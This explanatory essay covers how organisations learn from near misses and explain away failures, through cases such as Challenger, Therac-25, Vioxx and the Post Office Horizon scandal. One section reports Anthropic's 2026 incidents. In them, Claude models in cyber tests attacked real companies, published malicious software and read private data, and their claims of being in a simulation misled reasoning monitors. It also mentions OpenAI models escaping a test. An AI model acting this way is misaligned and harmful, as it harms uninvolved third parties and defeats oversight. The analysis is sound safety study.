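It is less clear that a frightening near miss makes people more careful than no near miss would. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than people who read about one with obvious damage or about no near miss. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a review for American workplace-safety specialists, concludes that a "vulnerable" near miss leaves people about as cautious as having no near-miss information. If so, a vivid description removes the false reassurance but adds little caution.

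The same review calls the research on near misses "unequivocal", which is too strong. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people valued or traded insurance against a loss decided by a roulette wheel with one losing field out of 18, and were paid according to the results. When the wheel stopped next to the losing field, people who valued the insurance on their own did not change their valuations. Those who traded in a market became slightly more cautious, and buyers raised their bids by about a quarter of the insurance's fair price.

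The roulette players knew the exact odds, so they could learn nothing about them from a near loss. Engineers with a damaged part usually don't know the odds, and they can also credit their own design when the part doesn't fail. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they show that the effect depends on the setting. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) questioned how much biases found in college students doing artificial tasks can explain about a disaster, particularly when the researchers have not studied the disaster in detail.

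BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more of them as near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Airline data also suggest that carriers learn more from near misses with obvious signs of danger. These are correlations, and leaders who emphasise safety may also differ from other leaders in other ways.

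### What a near miss should teach

Engineers can split the risk of an accident into two parts:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

Suppose a vehicle suffers damage on one flight in three, and one damaged flight in ten ends in its loss. The accident rate is then 1/3 × 1/10, or one flight in 30. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (29/30)^24, or about 44%, so an operator with no accidents in 24 flights could easily be running a risk that almost nobody would accept. About eight of those flights would have ended with a damaged vehicle, but none would appear in the accident record.

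Each safe return after damage is only weak evidence that the vehicle can survive damage. Suppose engineers initially think the chance that a damaged flight ends in a loss is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and consider the two equally likely. After eight damaged flights with no loss, the probability that the 1 in 10 figure is correct falls only from 50% to about 30%.

Meanwhile, the engineers have learnt much more about the precursor rate. If they had expected damage on one flight in 1,000 and now see it on one in three, their estimate of the overall risk per flight should rise from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 100. Someone reassured by the eight safe returns has noticed that damage is slightly less likely to cause an accident than expected, but overlooked how much more often it occurs. Nuclear regulators make formal estimates of this kind for events at power plants.

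The calculation assumes that the chance of surviving damage is the same on every flight. If that chance depends on the weather, for instance, surviving eight times in mild weather does not show what will happen in the cold.

### Challenger

The space shuttle had made 24 flights before Challenger took off on 28 January 1986. It broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

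The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments, and crews at the launch site connected them at field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed every joint, with the second as a backup. A layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure at ignition bent the joint slightly open, though the designers had expected it to close more tightly. Some engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design, but NASA kept it.

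In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with a primary O-ring that hot gas had eroded to a depth of about 1.3 mm. The design allowed for no erosion. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and changed the way workers applied it.

NASA had classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the second ring. In December 1982, after further tests, NASA changed the classification to "Criticality 1" because the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent open. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so in March 1983 it waived the requirement for the joint. Some documents kept the old classification, and some engineers still relied on the second ring.

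Erosion returned in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could remove at most 2.3 mm of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 2.4 mm missing. NASA accepted erosion within this limit. It had found damage to the field joints on only one of the first nine flights, but found it on six of the next fifteen. The presidential commission that investigated the accident linked the increase to a leak test meant to make the joints safer. A more forceful version of the test, introduced in 1984, could blow holes in the putty and probably made damage more frequent.

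In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, which meant that gas had got past them. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was undesirable but acceptable. That April, a primary ring in a similar joint near a booster's nozzle failed to seal and eroded by 4.3 mm, far more than the supposed maximum, and the gas then eroded the second ring. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until the problem was resolved. The manager responsible then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

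Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of this history, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that managers had mostly followed safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to launch. Engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. They then judged the next damage against what they had already accepted. At first they asked why the rings were eroding, later whether the erosion was within the limit, and then whether the second ring would hold.

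The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised one step in this reasoning. Officials had cited a safety factor of three because an early case of erosion had gone only about a third of the way to the centre of the ring. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend it to crack. The erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for assuming that the damage would stop at the same depth next time.

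On the evening before the launch, forecasters predicted temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would be too slow to fill the gap as the joint opened, and the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings at the January 1985 launch. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's charts gave ring temperatures for some ground tests but only two earlier flights. Gas had got past the rings on both flights, but one was the coldest so far and the other had launched at 75°F (24°C). After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

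The commission later criticised managers for comparing temperatures only among flights with damage. The seven such flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no clear pattern. The comparison left out the 16 flights whose recovered boosters had undamaged field joints. NASA had lost the boosters from one other flight at sea.

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
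|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the full record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F (−1°C), roughly the temperature at Challenger's launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20°F of that temperature, and that uncertainty was a reason to delay the launch.

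### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's specifications did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris, but the Columbia accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. At least six earlier flights had lost foam from the same part of the tank. Because the shuttles struck by foam had all come home, managers began to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented one of the boosters, and NASA cleared the next flight without solving the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures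 of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. Investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 cm across.

### How clear were the warnings?

The warnings in these histories seem obvious partly because the reader knows what happened next. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those who read that the British had won put the chance at more than half. This is hindsight bias, in which knowing the result changes people's view of the odds. Baron and Hershey note that it persists even when people try to answer as if they did not know the result. Outcome bias is a separate effect that changes how people judge a decision even when they know the true odds.

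Vaughan took this objection seriously and argued that the O-ring warnings were mixed and had become routine. For example, the six flights after the cold launch of January 1985 came back with undamaged field joints. The table above also benefits from hindsight. An analyst who knows that cold was the problem will sort the flights by temperature, but an engineer in 1985 could have sorted them by leak-test pressure, putty, booster weight or many other factors. One of these might have produced a striking pattern by chance. However, Thiokol's engineers had named cold as a danger before the accident, so they had a reason to compare the flights by temperature.

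Organisations also see many harmless anomalies, and a programme that stopped for every anomaly would never fly. Suppose a programme has 200 open anomalies, of which two could destroy the vehicle. A good review process flags 90% of the dangerous ones and only 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 22, and only one in 12 of those will be dangerous. Managers who investigate them will find mostly false alarms and may start to discount later warnings.

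This is a good argument against treating all anomalies alike, but it does not excuse NASA's handling of the O-rings. NASA had classified the joint as a part whose failure would destroy the shuttle, so engineers already knew how the damage could lead to an accident. They could have set aside hundreds of lesser anomalies and still given this one priority. A programme can also keep flying while it investigates a serious precursor, as long as it avoids conditions harsher than those it has already survived. In January 1986, NASA could have done this by waiting for a warmer day.

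### Telling a working defence from luck

Some near misses show that a system is safe. If an airliner loses one of its two engines during take-off and lands without injuries, the crew and the aircraft have done what they should. An investigator can distinguish this from luck by asking whether the defence that prevented the accident was specified beforehand, whether it worked as predicted and with the expected margin, and whether it would still have worked in less favourable conditions.

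The airliner passes. Regulators require manufacturers to show that this kind of aircraft can climb on one engine, and pilots practise doing so. Engineers can compare the actual climb with the predicted one. The requirement also covers heavy aircraft and hot days, when climbing is harder, so the safe landing did not depend on good weather.

The second ring in the nozzle joint stopped the gas in April 1985, but that did not prove the joint was safe, though someone could have called it a success for the backup. More than two years earlier, NASA had decided that it could not rely on the second ring in the field joints, which had a similar design. The erosion in the nozzle joint also went well beyond the calculated limit. The launch took place at 75°F, and nobody had shown that the ring would hold on a cold morning. The case of the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model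 is simpler. The blocking filters were not running, so the lack of harm is no evidence that they work.

A near miss still needs an investigation, because the defence that prevented the accident may soon be needed again. A backup that fails one time in 100 will fail about once in 1,000 years if it is needed once a decade, but about once in eight years if it is needed every month, even if it has worked every time so far.

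## How reported failures are explained away

When a patient is burned or money goes missing, the people responsible for the system often conclude that it is sound and that the cause lies elsewhere, such as in a user's mistake or a faulty instrument. They may well be right, but if they accept that explanation without checking it, the inquiry ends and any latent failure remains.

### Four explanations that can end an inquiry too early

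User error is the natural explanation when one person reports a fault and thousands of others use the same system without complaint. It is a fair conclusion if the records show the mistaken action, or if the trouble stops when somebody else does the same job with the same equipment. If people in many places make the same mistake, the design is probably part of the cause. A lack of other complaints is fairly weak evidence of user error, since other users may have the same problem without knowing it or may have blamed themselves.

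Another common explanation is that the test or the data are wrong. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, had arrived from Switzerland about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most physicists suspected a mistake. The team then found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing equipment, which was enough to produce the effect, and after they fixed the equipment the neutrinos no longer beat light. A reviewer who dismisses a result only because it looks implausible has much less evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have.

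Engineers may also blame a single faulty part. The case is strong if they can reproduce the failure with the part installed and stop it by fitting a new one. It is weak if the part works normally in bench tests and they blamed it because they could think of no other cause. Even when the part is broken, they have to explain why one broken part was enough to hurt somebody.

The last explanation is that the same failure could not happen here. Richard Cook and David Woods called this "distancing through differencing" in 2006, after studying how people at a manufacturing company reacted to a chemical fire. Staff concentrated on how their own equipment, procedures and colleagues differed from those involved in an accident, so they learnt little from it. Some differences matter, such as when a plant doesn't use the chemical that caught fire. Anyone who relies on a difference should be able to name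 a step that led to the accident and show that it can't occur at their own site. Better staff training, for example, matters only if poor training helped to cause the accident.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into place and the machine fired an electron beam at it, about a hundred times as strong as the beam used for electron treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. Earlier models had separate hardware interlocks that blocked the beam in that case, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

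AECL installed 11 Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of these accidents in 1993.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered electrons without spreading out the beam, and the company said it could not. In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused several times during a treatment and displayed a message that it had given no dose, so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed. The patient had a severe burn. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but they suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. They changed the design and claimed the new one was at least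 100,000 times safer.

In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel stripes of reddened skin. AECL already knew about the patient in Hamilton when it replied to the hospital in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused this, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

The company's confidence came partly from its 1983 safety analysis. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had dealt with programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the calculation. Because the analysis omitted the most likely cause of an overdose, an engineer who relied on it would conclude that an overdose was almost impossible.

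In March 1986, a man in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during radiation treatment, while the screen displayed "Malfunction 54". He was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and probably received more than 16,000 in under a second. Engineers from AECL, the machine's manufacturer, said that it could not overdose a patient and suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later, a second man received an overdose with the same message on the screen, and both men died.

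The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. The fault depended on typing speed, and she had become very quick at the keyboard. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the screen showed the correction, but part of the software didn't register it and the beam stayed at X-ray strength. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told them how fast they had to type.

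This explanation was correct but incomplete. In January 1987, another patient in Yakima received a fatal overdose because of a different programming error. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection, which would also work against undiscovered programming errors.

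### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Unlike AECL, which had called an injury impossible, Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, accepted the figures in its own trial but interpreted them in a way that cleared its drug. Merck had developed Vioxx to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and American regulators approved it in May 1999. The VIGOR trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut complications as those on naproxen.

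In the VIGOR trial, patients taking rofecoxib (Vioxx) had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group, which was almost the same size. The published article counted only 17 of the 20 because the other three happened after a cut-off date. The journal's editors criticised the omission in 2005.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no group on a placebo (a dummy pill), so the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. Merck also had some supporting evidence from 2001, when its scientists and outside researchers pooled 23 trials and estimated that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 16% lower on Vioxx than on placebo. But the margin of error ran from 49% lower to 38% higher, so a substantial increase in risk was still possible.

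The explanation also required naproxen to have prevented four out of five heart attacks, because the patients taking it had 4 and the other group had 20. Aspirin had prevented 44% of heart attacks in a well-known trial of American doctors, and most other trials found a smaller effect. Even if naproxen had halved the risk, the patients taking it would have had only about 8 heart attacks without it, still far fewer than 20.

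In September 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx presented the naproxen explanation without making clear that it was hypothetical. The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that Merck had set up to find out whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. In the Vioxx group, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

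That December, Peter Jüni and colleagues published an analysis in *The Lancet* that combined the available trials. They estimated that naproxen reduces the risk of a heart attack by only about 14%, and found that there was already enough evidence by the end of 2000 to show that Vioxx raised the risk. Merck's hypothesis was reasonable to investigate in 2000, but the company was wrong to rely on it for four years while millions of patients took the drug.

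### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, self-employed subpostmasters run most post offices. From 1999, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from the company that became Fujitsu's British subsidiary. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible and demanded the money. Many who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having such problems.

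Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. One of the accused was Seema Misra, whose branch in Surrey had a shortfall of about £74,000. She was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison in November 2010.

Fujitsu and the Post Office already knew of errors in Horizon. One, at a branch in Falkirk, came from a fault that had been in the system since 2000 and that Fujitsu fixed in 2006. Another affected about 60 branches in 2010. According to a note of a meeting that year between Fujitsu and Post Office staff, news of this second fault could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

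English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu held the detailed records. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, so a strange entry might not have come from the subpostmaster, but the Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

The Post Office defended Horizon by pointing out that it handled an enormous number of transactions correctly, but this was little help in judging whether a particular shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the system creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. Investigators see only the accounts that don't balance, so if dishonest subpostmasters cause another 14 shortfalls, half of the people under suspicion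 are innocent, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time.

About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Their technical expert drew on Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

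The Post Office took each shortfall as proof that the subpostmaster was to blame. Some subpostmasters did make mistakes, and a few probably stole, but showing which ones had done so would have required tracing each shortfall to a transaction, or at least finding the money.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic explained a group of AI incidents one way in July 2026 and another way in September. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published a week later, reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six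 runs made up three incidents at three organisations.

All the tests came from an outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to find a piece of hidden data on a fictional company's network and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, 15 real systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database as a result. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

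Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure occurs when a model's own tendencies depart from what its developers intended. On this account, the models followed their instructions and attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. Fortune (2026) repeated the explanation the next day.

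Anthropic avoided one kind of distancing by searching its own records in response to another company's accident. But its post also listed four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's: Anthropic had found the incidents through its own review, the models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, the failure was mainly operational, and the newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the claim that the failure was mainly operational and cast serious doubt on the claim about the newest model.

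The search had also missed an incident. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic on 2 September whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar (2026) also wrote that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

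A week after the letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It dated from January, earlier than the other three. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

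Anthropic next expanded its search well beyond its cybersecurity tests, to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

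In the September assessment, Anthropic still attributed the incidents to the open connection, but now also to two forms of misalignment. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

| Model | Explanation in July | Assessment in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation | Ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet |
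| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised that its target was real | Misread the evidence for most of the run, and may have stopped by luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | The same, which was reckless because it hardly questioned the assumption |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet found | Less worrying, because it repeatedly tried to abandon the task |

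The best evidence of biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognise output from real systems but rarely did so during the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

The researchers also reran the internal research model from points in its transcript. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In July, Anthropic had cautiously taken that decision as a sign that more advanced models might behave better, while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

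Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning made the same mistake when the company tested them. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model insisted it was in a simulation, so they classified its actions as harmless.

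The September account has its own weaknesses, because Anthropic used other language models to classify much of the evidence and could not check every judgement by hand. Anthropic also found no sign that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, and could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. But it revised its first explanation within six weeks and published the evidence against it. By comparison, Merck took four years to withdraw Vioxx, and the Post Office defended Horizon for about twenty years.

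An independent account of the incidents would help, and Anthropic has commissioned one from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings on incidents without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the incident investigation. The September findings therefore still rest mainly on Anthropic's own work.

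### Removing the alleged cause

A good explanation predicts what will happen when the alleged cause is absent. If a faulty switch caused the overdose in Hamilton, overdoses should have ended once AECL redesigned it, but four more patients received overdoses. If naproxen caused the difference in VIGOR, the difference should have disappeared in a trial without naproxen, but it persisted in APPROVe.

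The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault in its software as the Therac-25, but it also had hardware interlocks. When students at a teaching hospital in Chicago typed in unusual sequences, the machine blew its fuses, and nobody was hurt. This showed that the software fault was real, but it injured patients only on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks.

The Post Office could have done such a test cheaply by sending one of its own managers to run a branch with repeated shortfalls and keep a separate paper record of every transaction. If the shortfalls had continued, or the paper record hadn't matched Horizon's, the subpostmaster was probably not the cause. A month without a shortfall would have proved much less, since some of Horizon's faults appeared only now and then.

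Anthropic's researchers tried to correct Mythos 5's false belief by editing what it saw and running it again. They added evidence that the system was real shortly before the model committed itself to publishing the malicious software. The share of reruns in which it said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because the model held back when it had no room for doubt. But a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation if strong evidence against it made so little difference to what the model did.

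A failure can have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if either the tests had been sealed off from the internet or the models had stopped at the first clear sign of a real target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that because one partner built all the tests, the problem lies in the supply of evaluations and not in four separate models. A better partner would have prevented these four incidents, but to find out whether the models' behaviour was also a cause, someone has to look at a test without the misconfiguration.

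The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already given Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and again without the filters that come with released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

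## How the visibility of an incident changes what organisations learn

Anthropic had the records of its incidents but didn't search them until OpenAI disclosed an accident of its own. Other organisations, too, often investigate a fault only when an event draws attention to it, even if the evidence has been in their files for years.

### Salience, severity and information

Severe events usually draw a lot of attention, but a minor one can too if it happens close by. Managers at a small airline may think harder about a minor fire on one of their own aircraft than about a fatal crash on another continent.

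How much people can learn from an event depends on how far it should change their estimate of a risk, rather than on how severe it was. Highway engineers learn little from another fatal crash on an icy road because they already know that ice is dangerous. The first eroded O-ring on the space shuttle harmed nobody, yet it was strong evidence that the joint didn't work as its designers had intended.

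NASA did little after foam dented one of Atlantis's boosters in October 2002, but it gave the same fault far more attention after the loss of Columbia. Investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. NASA could have learnt many of the same lessons after the Atlantis flight.

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how an organisation can learn when it has only one accident to study, or none. It can examine the one event in great detail, collecting accounts from people with different interests and studying how people made decisions as well as the outcome. It can also use near misses and simulations to work out what might have happened. But people may settle on an account that everybody accepts and that is wrong.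 One accident can suggest a dozen possible causes, but it is weak evidence of how often each matters. March and his colleagues also pointed out that a near collision is ambiguous, because it is evidence both that a danger exists and that pilots can avoid it.

### Varied causes and repeated ones

Airlines are a good subject for research on this question because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, keeps detailed records of what went wrong. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used these records to examine whether an airline improves more after events with varied causes or after events with similar ones. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997.

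Two people read the reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. The researchers then measured the variety of causes with the formula −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Each airline's score came from its previous three years, with recent events counting most.

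Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer such events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event predicted about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events predicted about 1.7 fewer. These are large effects, since the average rate was about 4.

Haunschild and Sullivan also considered the opposite prediction, that an airline that keeps having the same problem might fix it sooner because repetition makes the cause easier to notice. They found this only for events with a single cause. Otherwise, airlines that had experienced more problems of one kind did not have fewer of them later.

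One airline executive gave an example of how variety among incidents might help an organisation learn. A pilot took off without de-icing his aircraft and had an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the covers on two engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. Each case looked like carelessness, but when the airline considered them together, it noticed that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying to keep flights on time, and the pressure to do so was the latent failure. If both incidents had involved icing, the airline would probably have only issued a reminder about de-icing.

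The benefit did not extend to the major carriers, which improved as the whole industry gained experience. The results also don't suggest that airlines generally learn more from worse accidents. A one-point increase in the average severity of an airline's past events, rated from 1 to 4, predicted about two more events per 100,000 departures. For airlines with few types of aircraft, more severe events predicted slightly fewer. The overall result may simply mean that badly run airlines have more accidents and worse ones.

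### Which near misses airlines learn from

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so airlines could learn a great deal from them. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model compared each airline with itself at different times, so permanent differences between airlines cannot explain the result. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

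In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen said that airlines learn from a near miss only if it fits a category they recognise and they know that this category has caused accidents before. A latent failure that could cause a new kind of accident meets neither condition. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen added that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, so the problem is probably worse elsewhere.

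Even a well-recorded near miss can be hard to interpret. Researchers used one month of ground surveillance data from four American airports to count how often two taxiing aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, and none of these aircraft collided.

| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within three seconds of a collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
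| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |

Atlanta had by far the most close calls, but it also had the most traffic, and its rate was slightly lower than Minneapolis's. A manager who looked only at the number of alarming events would still start with Atlanta. The Georgetown article wrongly states that such close calls were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. Memphis had the fewest close calls and the highest rate, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on five events. Madsen and his colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are good at working with aircraft close together.

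### Do organisations really learn more from failure?

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied rocket launches, where success and failure are usually easy to tell apart. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes helped less. The researchers estimated that organisations retained 89% of the knowledge from a failure after a year, but only 34% of the knowledge from a success. At those rates, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% from a success.

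*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a serious problem with this kind of research. Many researchers use the numbers of past successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail, but this method can indicate learning even when the data are random.

Suppose a company's launches fail at random 1% of the time and its engineers never learn anything. Its first failure comes on launch 80 and its second on launch 230. To measure the effect of past successes, the statistical model compares launches with the same number of earlier failures. Launches 1 to 80 form one group, with no earlier failures, and launches 81 to 230 form another, with one. In both groups only the last launch failed, because each failure ends a group. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. Since the company's real failure rate isn't rising, the model offsets this by making past failures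 seem to reduce the risk.

The researchers ran the method on 1,000 sets of random data and found a statistically significant effect in most of them. When they applied it to American liver transplants, past deaths seemed to make later operations safer, but the effect was only about half as large as the one in random data. A better method was to examine what happened immediately after a death. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a normal risk of about 1%. Learning would have lowered the risk. It may have risen because the same temporary problem at the centre affected both patients.

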